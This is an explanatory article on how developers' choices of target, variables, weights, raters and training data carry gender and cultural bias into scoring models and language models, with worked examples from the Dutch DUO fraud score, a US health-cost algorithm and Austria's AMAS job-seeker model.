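# Design bias: how developers' choices of variables, weights and training language carry gender and cultural assumptions into AI systems

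## What design bias is and where it enters a model

From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave a fraud-risk score to every student who drew the higher grant for living away from home. It based the score on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. The score used no information about ethnic origin, yet in 2014 it put students with a non-European migration background in the high-risk categories twice as often as students with a Dutch background, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024).

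A system has design bias when its developers' choices or assumptions make it treat groups unequally or work less well for some of them. Social bias is prejudice or inequality that already exists in society and reaches a system through its data. Both kinds can involve gender or culture. A system has a gender bias if it treats women, men or non-binary people differently, or works less well for some of them. It has a cultural bias if it does this to people who differ in language, dialect, national origin or values, so the DUO score is a case of cultural bias.

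### Design bias and social bias

The distinction builds on a framework that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996. Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996) summarise it in *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*. They call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, which excludes random faults and regular errors that harm nobody unfairly. They sort biases by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes, including the designers' own. Technical bias arises while engineers solve technical problems, for instance when they turn something that is not a quantity into a number. Emergent bias appears only in use, often because the users differ from those the designers had in mind. For example, American educational software of the time often rewarded competitive, individual play, which put pupils from cultures that prize cooperation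 at a disadvantage.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to language technology. It defines design bias as occurring when researchers make choices, often shaped by their own background, that cause a dataset or model to work systematically better for some populations than for others. It equates social bias with the pre-existing bias of Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 framework, and design bias with emergent bias. These pairings fit poorly, because Friedman and Nissenbaum counted a designer's own prejudice as pre-existing bias, and their emergent bias came from a mismatch with users, usually some time after the design was finished. It seems better to say that design bias can fall into any of the framework's three categories, since it always involves a developer's choice, which may come from prejudice, technical convenience or a failure to imagine some of the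 users.

Santy and colleagues give two examples that distinguish design bias from social bias. A model that pairs men with doctors and women with nurses has social bias, because it learned a stereotype from its training text. A captioning system that fails to recognize women's speech has design bias. The captioning example comes from *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017). That study used videos in which speakers name their own accent and found that captions were less accurate for women and for speakers from Scotland.

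The gender part of that finding is out of date. *AHELM* (2025), a broad test of audio models, found no statistically significant difference between male and female speakers in most comparisons. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate (roughly the share of words a system gets wrong) of 11.1% for both women and men on one test set, Common Voice, but 6.8% for women and 9.0% for men on another, Fair-Speech. On recordings of African American English, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) found higher error for men in every system, though the difference was significant in only some of them. The group that a speech system serves worst can therefore change with the system and the test set. A gap is design bias only to the extent that developers' choices, such as whose recordings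 to collect, produced it.

An assumption is easier to see in the cultural half of the example. Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy*, found that YouTube's captions made the fewest errors on General American speech and on white speakers. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, note that YouTube offers only one automatic-caption option for Spanish, the official language of twenty-one countries. Its developers either decided that one version of Spanish was enough or assumed so without questioning it.

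Social bias and design bias are hard to separate in training data. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) distinguishes data-driven from design-driven bias, but also stresses that training data are the product of earlier decisions about what to measure, how to define categories and whose experience to record. Choosing a dataset is also a design decision. A developer who trains a hiring model on a firm's old personnel files brings in the firm's prejudices, which are social bias, through a choice that could have been different. Santy and colleagues count the choice of training data among design choices and give mundane reasons for it: a researcher works in their native language, or uses a dataset a coworker made. If another source, label or variable would have narrowed a gap between groups without any change in society, that much of the gap is design bias, whatever prejudice the records also contain.

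### The parts of a scoring model

A scoring model turns recorded facts about a person into a score, which an organisation uses to rank or select people. Each fact is a variable, and its weight sets how much and in which direction it moves the score. The threshold is the score at which the organisation acts.

DUO's model was a set of hand-written rules with no machine learning, and *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) prints it in full. A table gave each student a base number according to their age and distance from their parents. The algorithm added up to 30 points if DUO's record of the student's age differed in certain ways from the municipality's, then multiplied the result by a factor for education: 1.2 for the two lowest vocational levels, 1.1 for the two higher ones, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university.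 For example, a student of 19 or 20 who lived between 5 and 10 kilometres from their parents, and whose records agreed, had a base number of 65. The final score was 65 × 1.2 = 78 at the lowest vocational levels and 65 × 0.8 = 52 at university. High risk began at 60, so education alone determined whether this student was classed as high risk. Students with a non-European background were more often in vocational education and lived near their parents more often, which made both variables proxies for origin. Amnesty International reports that these students made up 22% of grant holders in 2014 and 36% of the high-risk group.

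The ministry, DUO and several municipalities exchanged ideas about the factors at a workshop in March 2010, and the developers then judged the profile by experience and "common sense". Later investigators found no document that justified the weights. DUO reasoned that younger students and those at lower educational levels live away from home less often. Amnesty International objects that a group's tendency to live with its parents is no indication of fraud. That goes a little too far, because the tendency can raise the share of claims that are false. Suppose that 4% of the students who live at home falsely claim the higher grant, and that everyone who lives away claims it honestly. In a group of 100 with 50 at home, 2 of 52 claims are false, about 4%. With 80 at home, it is 3.2 of 23.2, about 14%. The assumption was reasonable enough to test, but DUO's pilots only counted how many of the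 selected students were in breach and did not check whether each variable's weight was justified. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study that DUO commissioned after journalists had raised the alarm, examined random samples from 2014 and 2017. These supported some of the distance categories but gave too little support for education or age.

Algorithm Audit found no sign that anyone at DUO meant to discriminate. A developer can build an assumption into a weight without ever having thought about the people it will affect. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical analysis, separates the question of where a bias is located in a system from the question of who is to blame for it, because people build discriminatory systems both knowingly and by accident. Even without evidence of intent, the Dutch state has accepted liability for the damage and set aside 80 million euros,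 according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*.

DUO's developers chose their weights by hand. More often, developers have a fitting procedure calculate them from past cases, and a standard method for this is logistic regression. It begins with a plain sum. An invented model for inviting job applicants to interview might compute

z = −2 + 0.3 × (years of experience) + 1.0 × (fluent in the office language) − 0.8 × (recent career break)

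where the last two variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The sum can take any value, so the model passes it through a curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, large positive sums give probabilities near 1, and large negative sums give probabilities near 0. A fluent applicant with five years' experience and no career break has z = 0.5 and p = 0.62. With a break, the same applicant has z = −0.3 and p = 0.43. An applicant with the same experience and no break who isn't fluent has z = −0.5 and p = 0.38. If the firm sets its threshold at 0.5, it invites only the first applicant. The formula doesn't include gender or origin, but if more women than men among otherwise similar applicants have taken breaks, the firm will turn down more women.

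The fitting procedure computes a penalty for each past applicant whose outcome is known. If p is the model's predicted probability of the outcome, the penalty is −ln(p) if the outcome occurred (for example, the firm hired the person) and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. The procedure then searches for the weights that make the total penalty smallest. This calculation involves no personal judgment, but people have already chosen the target, the variables and the past cases, and someone must still choose the threshold.

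"Weight" has two other meanings in this field. A sample weight applies to a training example rather than a variable. If developers give each woman in the records a sample weight of 2, her penalty counts double during fitting, as though she appeared twice, but the 2 is not used to calculate any applicant's score. Engineers also use "weights" for the parameters of a neural network, which links many small units that each compute a weighted sum similar to z and pass it through a curve. A large network has billions of these parameters, and hardly any of them corresponds to a named fact, so nobody can read off what fluency or a career break contributes, as they can from the formula above.

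### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Its developers first gather a training corpus, which today consists largely of web pages, and decide which sources and languages to include. Next they apply a quality filter, which may be a rule, such as a block list that removes every page containing certain words, or a classifier that scores pages and removes those with low scores. People write the block list and choose the examples of good and bad text for the classifier. Santy and colleagues give block lists and toxicity filters as examples of design bias because they can marginalise minority voices.

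A program called a tokenizer then cuts the remaining text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The usual method builds that vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together in a sample of text. The developers choose the sample and the vocabulary's size. If a language is rare in the sample, its words tend to be split into more and shorter pieces.

During training, the network computes probabilities for the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. The penalty is again −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave the actual token. It is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 3.0 when p is 0.05. Logistic regression uses the same penalty, but with two outcomes instead of tens of thousands of possible tokens. Stereotypes enter at this point without any further decision by the developers. If "she" follows "the nurse said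 that" more often than "he" does in the corpus, giving "she" a higher probability than "he" lowers the average penalty.

A network trained only in this way continues text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers first train it on example answers and then usually ask raters to compare pairs of answers. They fit a reward model to the ratings and adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers have another model do part of the rating by applying a list of written principles. Values can enter when people recruit the raters, write their instructions and draft the principles. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies these entry points and others beyond post-training: the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation), the wording of users' prompts, and the evaluation, where a designer's idea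 of a right answer can become the target.

An auditor can identify the factor 1.2 in DUO's score. But companies offer many language models only through an interface that hides the corpus and the ratings, so outsiders have to infer design choices from the model's answers.

### Selection rates and error rates

An auditor finds unequal treatment by counting. As an invented example, suppose that an agency uses a scoring model to select 200 people for a fraud check and later learns which of them committed fraud.

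| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules, selected | 16 | 6 |
| Broke the rules, not selected | 4 | 4 |
| Kept the rules, selected | 8 | 18 |
| Kept the rules, not selected | 72 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the model selects, which is 24% for both men and women (24 of 100 in each group). The *false positive rate* is the share of people who should not be selected but are, which is 10% for men (8 of 80) and 20% for women (18 of 90). The *false discovery rate* is the share of selected people who should not have been selected, which is 33% for men (8 of 24) and 75% for women (18 of 24).

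Under this model, an innocent woman is twice as likely to be checked as an innocent man, and three in four of the women checked have done nothing wrong. An auditor who compared only selection rates would miss this. The problem has no easy fix because a larger share of the men broke the rules. Given that difference, no model that selects any innocent people can equalize the selection rate, the risk of a check for innocent people, and the share of checked people who are innocent across men and women.

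The rates also require different data. Calculating a selection rate requires only the model's output, so Holstege and colleagues could compare high-risk classifications across 298,882 students, although DUO had established the true outcome for only 3,179. Calculating a false discovery rate requires the true outcome for everyone selected. Algorithm Audit reports that 38.9% of the students selected by DUO's procedure in 2014 were in breach, which implies a false discovery rate of about 61%. That figure describes the whole procedure, not just the score, because caseworkers then chose students for house visits by hand. Within the high-risk group, they chose students with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as students with a Dutch background. Amnesty International suspects that the actual false discovery rate was higher, because the law had lowered DUO's burden of proof and some of the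 students found in breach were probably innocent.

A false positive rate is the hardest to get because it requires knowing how many unchecked people were innocent, which takes a random sample. In 2014, DUO drew a random sample of 387 students and found about 14 (3.6%) in breach, which is very few to divide among four types of education and five age groups.

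## Do developers' own assumptions reach the model?

DUO's developers set the weights by experience and "common sense", so their beliefs about students directly affected the score. When a fitting procedure calculates the weights from past cases, it is less obvious how a developer's beliefs affect the model. A bias in the model might come from the engineer who built it or from the records used, and an auditor with limited time needs to know which to examine first.

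### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested the two explanations against each other in a field experiment. They asked each of about 400 machine-learning engineers to write an algorithm that predicts people's maths performance from the biographical facts on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The engineers produced 8.2 million predictions. The data came from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, which includes a standardised test, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a real score. About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average. Men made up 71% of the engineers.

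The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received a representative training sample, and the other three received a sample skewed against women. The experiment's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's *Biased Programmers?* (2019), calls the skewed sample a "dataset of convenience" because it contains people who fit the stereotype of who is good at maths. One of these three groups got nothing else and served as the control. Another also got a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the last got the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

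An invented example shows the effect of such a sample. Suppose that men average 265 points and that four women score 220, 250, 280 and 310, also an average of 265. If the sample leaves out the woman with 310, the women's average drops to 250. A model fitted to this sample with gender as a variable will then learn to subtract 15 points from a woman's predicted score, although no engineer wrote such a rule. To catch this, the researchers ran a counterfactual test in which the algorithms scored candidates who were identical except for gender.

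Most of the bias came from the skewed data. About a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers' effort. Those with the representative sample worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives, which the researchers also varied at random. Students, for instance, faced a higher or lower pass mark and could earn more or less extra credit. The one-third figure is the only effect size in the four-page summary, which gives only the direction of the other results.

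Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, members of minorities or low in implicit bias wrote less biased code. They measured implicit bias with a test of how readily a person associates men rather than women with careers. VentureBeat misread the study at first and corrected its headline and text, which now say that individual engineers were all more or less equally biased. The corrected claim is still a little stronger than the finding, because the study could have missed a moderate difference. Women made up 29% of the 400 engineers, or about 29 in each group, and only around 20 engineers in the whole experiment were Black or Latino.

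Gender did matter to the pattern of errors. Two men's predictions were more likely to go wrong in the same places, so averaging a man's model with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's. If two models' errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

In a hypothetical example, averaging two models removes 10% of the error variance if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 30% if the correlation is 0.4. But averaging cannot remove an error that both models share. If each underrates women by 15 points, so does the average. The result is therefore a good argument for mixed teams as a way to improve accuracy, but a much weaker one for mixed teams as a way to treat women and men alike.

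The reminder also made the algorithms more accurate mainly by reducing the scatter of their errors rather than the systematic part. The technical paper reduced bias among engineers who understood it. But most engineers given the paper did not follow its advice, and that group's algorithms ended up worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

Developers can still be responsible for bias. The researchers chose the skewed sample in this experiment, but in a firm a developer or manager makes that choice, and it counts as a design choice in the sense used here. The experiment also left the engineers few other choices, because the researchers had fixed the target and the available variables. They rewarded accuracy on a representative test group, so an engineer who acted on mistaken assumptions about women and maths would have scored worse. Real projects often have vaguer instructions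 and no such test.

### Filling gaps in the requirements

Johansen, Pedersen and Johansen (2021), in *Studying human-to-computer bias transference*, studied how people handle incomplete instructions. They asked participants to imagine programming a children's game in which the player places the letter H on one side of a vertical line. The letters A, E and F are already on the left, and B, C, D and G are on the right. The program rewards a correct placement, but the instructions don't specify which side is correct, so the participant has to decide.

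People gave three main reasons for where they put H. Some put it on the left so that each side had four letters. Some put it on the left because H, like A, E and F, has only straight lines. Others put it on the right because they saw a sequence (one letter left, three right, two left, so four right). The researchers expected balance to appeal to psychology students, shape to people in the arts and pattern to computer science students, and recruited about 300 participants from those backgrounds.

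Psychology students appealed to balance more often than computer science students, who preferred the pattern (χ² = 8.17, p = 0.004, 71 usable answers). Among participants who had read nothing that might sway them, 58% of the psychology students and 21% of the computer science students appealed to balance.

Johansen and colleagues attribute the difference to background, but the groups also took the survey under different conditions. The psychology students answered wherever they liked and explained their choices in their own words, and the researchers could interpret only 58% of their explanations. The computer science students sat in a lecture hall during a logic course and could pick an explanation from a list, which raised the usable share to 84%. The arts participants also had the list, and 70% of the unswayed participants in that group chose the pattern, close to the 71% among computer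 scientists. The list or the classroom may explain as much of the difference as field of study does.

The researchers also tried to influence participants' assumptions. Before the task, each participant read a short story about the philosopher who had supposedly invented the puzzle. Participants were randomly assigned a version about a life of harmony and balance, beauty and the arts, or order and continuity, or a control version with no such theme. None of the themes had a statistically significant effect on the answers. Answers based on balance were more common with the balance story than in the control group (43% against 28%), as were answers based on shape with the arts story (16% against 9%). Answers based on the pattern were less common with the order story (52% against 63%), the opposite of the intended effect.

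This evidence is thin, and the task limits it further. Nobody wrote a program, the position of a letter harms no one, and "cultural background" here mostly means a university course. The paper describes the study as a first step. Its most useful result for design bias may be incidental. The researchers found only two answers that pointed out that the puzzle had no single right solution, while nearly everyone else made an assumption to solve it and didn't mention doing so. DUO's developers were in a similar position when they had to decide how many points a student's age was worth.

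### Whose judgments the labels match

In the maths experiment, the target was a test result that no engineer's opinion could change. Many language datasets instead depend on people to judge whether a sentence is hateful or an action rude, and the model learns those judgments as the truth. Santy and colleagues therefore started with finished datasets and models and examined whose judgments they resemble.

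The researchers drew 300 items from Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday actions labelled by how acceptable they are, and 300 from Dynahate, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements. Volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn something about themselves, rated the items again. The study collected 16,299 ratings from 1,096 people in 87 countries. For each demographic group, the researchers averaged the ratings of each item and computed the correlation between those averages and the dataset's labels or a model's output. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

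| Raters | Social Chemistry labels | Dynahate labels | GPT-4 on acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in English-speaking countries | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Grew up in Confucian countries | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Grew up in Protestant Europe | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Grew up in African-Islamic countries | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Grew up in Latin America | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Native English speakers | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
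| Other native language | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Men | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Women | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Non-binary people's ratings matched both datasets and every model less closely than men's and women's did. The Western tilt was not uniform, since on hate speech GPT-4's answers correlated more strongly with those of raters from Confucian countries (0.52) than with those of raters from English-speaking ones (0.41).

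Part of the gap between countries is probably noise. People from English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 ratings of the Social Chemistry items, about 28 per item. Latin Americans supplied 281, fewer than one per item. An average of 28 opinions is much steadier than a single opinion, so the smaller group would show a lower correlation even if both groups thought alike. If α measures how far raters within a group agree, the reliability of an average of n ratings is roughly

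nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

and dividing a correlation by the square root of the reliability gives an estimate without the noise. With the agreement figures that Santy and colleagues report, the English-speaking countries move from 0.76 to about 0.77, while Latin America moves from 0.45 to roughly 0.7. The gap between native and non-native speakers holds up better, because both groups are large: 0.76 and 0.62 become about 0.77 and 0.68. These are rough estimates, too rough to rank the smaller groups, but they suggest that the language gap is real and that some of the country gaps are much smaller than they look.

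A correlation also doesn't measure differences in severity. If women rated every action one point more harshly than men, both groups' ratings would have the same correlation with the labels. Women did rate "Telling a woman what to do" almost one point more harshly, giving it an average of −1.33 compared with −0.38 from men. The nearly equal figures for men and women in the table therefore do not show that a model trained on these labels would draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable actions where women would.

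The study provides little direct evidence about developers. The researchers measured volunteers' opinions and collected nothing about the people who had designed the datasets, but they could compare the volunteers with the original raters. Social Chemistry's raters were largely white, college-educated American women in their thirties, and Dynahate's were mostly young, white, British women who spoke English natively. The datasets' labels agreed well with the opinions of volunteers from similar groups. The raters' judgments therefore seem to reach the labels, as they also do when a company hires raters to train a reward model. The developers may have chosen these raters because they assumed that Americans' judgments would hold everywhere, or simply because they were easy to recruit. Most workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a popular marketplace for such work, are in the United States and India.

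This removes most of the apparent conflict with Cowgill's experiment. A person's background affects a model much more when that person supplies the judgments the model learns as truth than when they write code around a fixed target and fixed data. An auditor should therefore start with the data and ask who chose and labelled them. The gender or origin of the engineers who fitted the model is a poor guide to its bias.

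### When an AI model writes the score

A developer can now ask a language model to write an entire function, such as one that scores loan applicants, and the model picks the variables and often the weights. The developer seldom specifies which facts about a person should count.

Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, tested ten language models on seven tasks, including predicting creditworthiness, insurance charges and employee performance. Each of their 350 prompts listed attributes the model could use. Some were relevant, some were sensitive, such as race, sex and age, and three were absurd, such as favourite colour. The researchers asked for two kinds of program. In one, the language model wrote the rules itself as if-statements, much as DUO's developers did by hand. In the other, it wrote code to train a model such as a logistic regression, so it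 chose the variables and the fitting procedure set their weights.

On average, a given sensitive attribute appeared in about 59% of the if-statement programs and 88% of the training programs. The models were selective about which attributes they used. In the training programs, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B used 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of the absurd ones. When the researchers raised the number of other attributes in a crime-prediction task from 5 to 90, Llama's use of sensitive attributes fell from 90% to 20% in if-statement programs, but only from 95% to 93% in training programs. A general request to avoid biased code had little effect. Explicitly banning sensitive attributes and telling the model to think step by step narrowed the gap between the two kinds of program the most, but did not close it.

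Bui and colleagues call the inclusion of sensitive attributes deliberate, because the language models mostly left out the absurd attributes and kept the sensitive ones. "Deliberate" seems too strong, because the models may have reproduced common practice. Much published example code feeds every plausible column of these well-known datasets into a classifier. The researchers did not test for the cause.

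Their measure also captures the risk of bias rather than biased outcomes. A model that includes a sensitive variable may give it a weight close to zero after fitting, and a model that leaves the variable out may still be biased. DUO's score would have passed this test for origin, because it contained no information on it.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, examined the weights in code written by AI models. They asked nine small open models to complete functions that score job candidates, university applicants and patients awaiting treatment. The prompts included an example of an unbiased function and did not mention fairness. A program then searched the code for lines that change the score according to a sensitive attribute. A function that added 5 points for men and none for women counted as biased, as would one that favoured women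 to offset a disadvantage.

By this measure, 64% of the functions were biased when the models answered directly and 40% when they reasoned first. Reasoning made unequal weights less frequent, but no less unequal where they occurred. It also lowered the average code quality score, given by an automatic checker of errors and style, from 0.72 to 0.59. Biased reasoning often led to biased code, most often in the medical tasks (56%). Sun and colleagues also found biased functions after reasoning that contained no bias, so checking only the reasoning would miss some biased code.

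Bias rates differ greatly between models and attributes. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports overall rates from 28% for CodeLlama 70B to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Claude 3 Haiku's rate for gender was 5%. These models are old, and those in the other studies are also well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. The percentages are good evidence that coding models can build unequal treatment into a score, but they don't reliably indicate how often current models do so.

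A third measure comes closest to capturing the effect on the people being scored. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write decision functions and ran them on three standard datasets. They changed one attribute of each person at a time and called a function biased if the decision changed for more than 10% of people. They acknowledge that the 10% threshold is not derived from theory. Of the functions that predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, 78% were biased on sex and 93% on marital status, but none on race or region. Of those that predict reoffending, 74% were biased on sex and 7% on race. Post-training may have made GPT-4o less likely to use race, but not sex, in its decision functions, although the study did not examine this.

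Chen and colleagues also tested how the developer's instruction affects bias. When they told GPT-4o to use every attribute in a credit dataset, 62% of the functions were biased on sex. When they let it choose which attributes were essential, the figure fell to 21%. But the share biased on age rose from 85% to 94%, probably because the decision then depended on fewer attributes, usually including age.

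## Choosing what a scoring model predicts, from which variables and with what weights

The engineers in the maths experiment had an unusually good target because everyone in their data had taken the same standardised test. Most organisations have no comparable measure. A hospital wants to know which patients will need the most help next year, but its databases hold diagnoses, treatments and bills. A developer has to choose one of these as the target, and the model learns to predict it, whether or not it matches patients' needs.

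### Cost as a stand-in for illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of such a choice in a commercial model that American health systems use to pick patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. The manufacturer trained the model to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year from the past year's insurance claims. The variables included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race.

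The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 with the patients' later bills and medical records.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

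A given score corresponded to nearly the same cost for Black and white patients, but not to the same level of illness. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients were sicker than white patients, and had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

Both results can be true because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and to distrust and unequal treatment within the health system. Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses, but one sees several specialists and costs $12,000, while the other can rarely get away from work and costs $9,000. A model that predicted cost perfectly would still rank the first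 patient higher. This could happen even if race weren't an input, because a patient who got little care last year has low past costs, which predict low future ones.

The unequal care is social bias. The researchers then trained new models on the same patients in the same way, changing only the target. When the target was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, they made up 26.7%. The social bias was the same in both cases, so this gap is design bias. The illness model was less useful to a hospital that wants to identify high-cost patients, since those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

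In the study's headline result, the Black share of automatically selected patients rises from 17.7% under the original model to 46.5% without the bias. The 46.5% comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They made swaps in only one direction, so sicker white patients below the cut-off never moved up. The simulation also relied on illnesses that a hospital could not have known about when it calculated the scores. The 26.7% is therefore a better estimate of what a different target would achieve.

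Cost was an understandable choice, since the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also used accuracy in predicting cost to compare the ten most widely used tools of this kind. But the programmes save money by preventing emergencies, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Predicting the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays would therefore have suited even the financial purpose better than predicting total cost.

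Doctors did little to correct for the score's bias. The hospital asked them to consider enrolling every patient who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. If enrolment had depended on the score alone, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Ninety days of work as a stand-in for a job

A target may put women at a disadvantage in a similar way. The Public Employment Service Austria (AMS) commissioned AMAS, a scoring model, to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work. The agency planned to spend the most on people with middling chances. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) document the model in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, written for Synthesis Forschung, the firm that built it. A job seeker counted as a short-term success after at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months,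 and as a long-term success after at least 180 days within 24 months.

The 90 days are a total, so three one-month jobs count as much as one lasting job. The definition also counts days rather than hours or pay. If women more often take short or part-time jobs, the records will count many of them as successes, and the model will predict good chances for women like them, which under AMAS meant less support.

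Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, found that young women in Vienna met the 90-day target about nine percentage points more often than young men. They suggest that short-term jobs could be the reason, but they did not measure how long the jobs lasted, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. The AMS could have tested it by checking how many of the people who met the target were out of work again a year later. The AMS chose the time spans itself, and Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, report that the Austrian Ombudsman Board criticised the lack of any explanation for them.

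Both versions of the target also leave out how much support would help each person, a weakness that affects everyone. The AMS wanted to spend money where it would do the most good, and in its experience expensive programmes did little for people with very good or very poor prospects. But AMAS predicted only whether people would find work with the support they were likely to get. A woman with a 20% chance of finding work might gain more from a training course than a man with a 50% chance, and their scores would not show this.

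### Proxies and omitted variables

After choosing what the model predicts, a developer who wants to treat groups alike may leave out gender or origin. The effect of leaving them out depends on which other variables the model uses.

An employer has performance scores for 100 men and 100 women. Forty of the women and 10 of the men have taken a career break. Suppose first that a break lowers the score by 10 points and that gender makes no difference. If the developer includes gender but not career breaks, the fitted weight for "female" will be

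0 + (−10) × (0.40 − 0.10) = −3

In general, the fitted weight is the variable's own effect plus the product of the omitted variable's effect and how much more common the omitted variable is in one group than in the other. This is exact for a plain sum and approximate for logistic regression. Gender has no effect of its own here, but every woman loses 3 points, including the 60 who never took a break.

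Now suppose that breaks make no difference but supervisors underrate women by 3 points. The developer deletes gender and keeps career breaks. Women make up 80% of the people with a break (40 of 50) and 40% of those without one (60 of 150), so the fitted weight for a break will be

0 + (−3) × (0.80 − 0.40) = −1.2

The career break has become a proxy for gender. Deleting the gender variable reduced the average gap between women's and men's predicted scores from 3 points to 0.36, but a model with more proxies like this could reproduce more of the gap. The ten men who took a break also now lose 1.2 points because of a prejudice against women.

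### Gender and care duties in the Austrian model

AMAS's developers included gender as a variable. Holl and colleagues published the weights of one AMAS model, a logistic regression that predicts the short-term target at the start of unemployment for people with four complete years of Austrian insurance records.

| Variable | Weight |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 |
| Female | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
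| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 |
| Apprenticeship or intermediate vocational school | +0.28 |
| Higher secondary school or university | +0.01 |
| Care duties | −0.15 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Production occupation (rather than services) | +0.17 |
| Regional labour market of type 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 (rather than 1) | −0.34 / −0.18 / −0.83 / −0.82 |
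| Employed for less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
| Registered with the AMS in one / two / three or four of those years | +0.65 / +1.19 / +1.98 |
| At least one earlier registration of 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Earlier support measure / training / subsidised job | −0.57 / −0.21 / −0.43 |

One example is a man under 30 from another EU country who has finished an apprenticeship and worked steadily in production. He has no health impairment, lives in a type 1 region and has never registered with the AMS. His sum is 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.28 + 0.17 = 0.71, which the logistic curve converts to a 67% chance. A woman with the same record has a sum of 0.57 and a 64% chance.

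AMAS put anyone above 66% in the high-chance group, which was to receive less support. The man would be in that group, and the woman would be in the middle group, where the AMS concentrated its spending. The weight of −0.14 caused a public outcry because people saw it as discrimination against women, but in this case it would have helped the woman get support.

Near the lower threshold it could do the opposite. People with less than a 25% chance of meeting the long-term target went into the low-chance group. Holl and colleagues give no weights for the long-term model, but if it also subtracted 0.14 for women, a record that gave a man a 27% chance would give a woman 24% and put her in the low-chance group.

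Accounts differ on how much support that group stood to lose. Allhutter and colleagues describe a plan to give its members fewer support measures and assign them to an outside organisation. PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the later court case, reports that members kept access to 90–95% of the measures but not to expensive specialised training. Advisers could overrule the classification.

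The AMS defended the weight as a reflection of the "harsh reality" of the labour market. This defence has some merit, because if women have poorer chances than men with the same records, a model without gender will tend to overrate them, and some will score above 66% and lose support. But a weight that is right on average can be wrong for many of the women it applies to. Allhutter and colleagues object that employers in some sectors prefer women, while the model subtracts the same 0.14 from every woman's sum. The developers could have estimated a separate gender weight for each sector, but they had reduced all occupations to two categories, production and services, so this would have separated few of the relevant cases.

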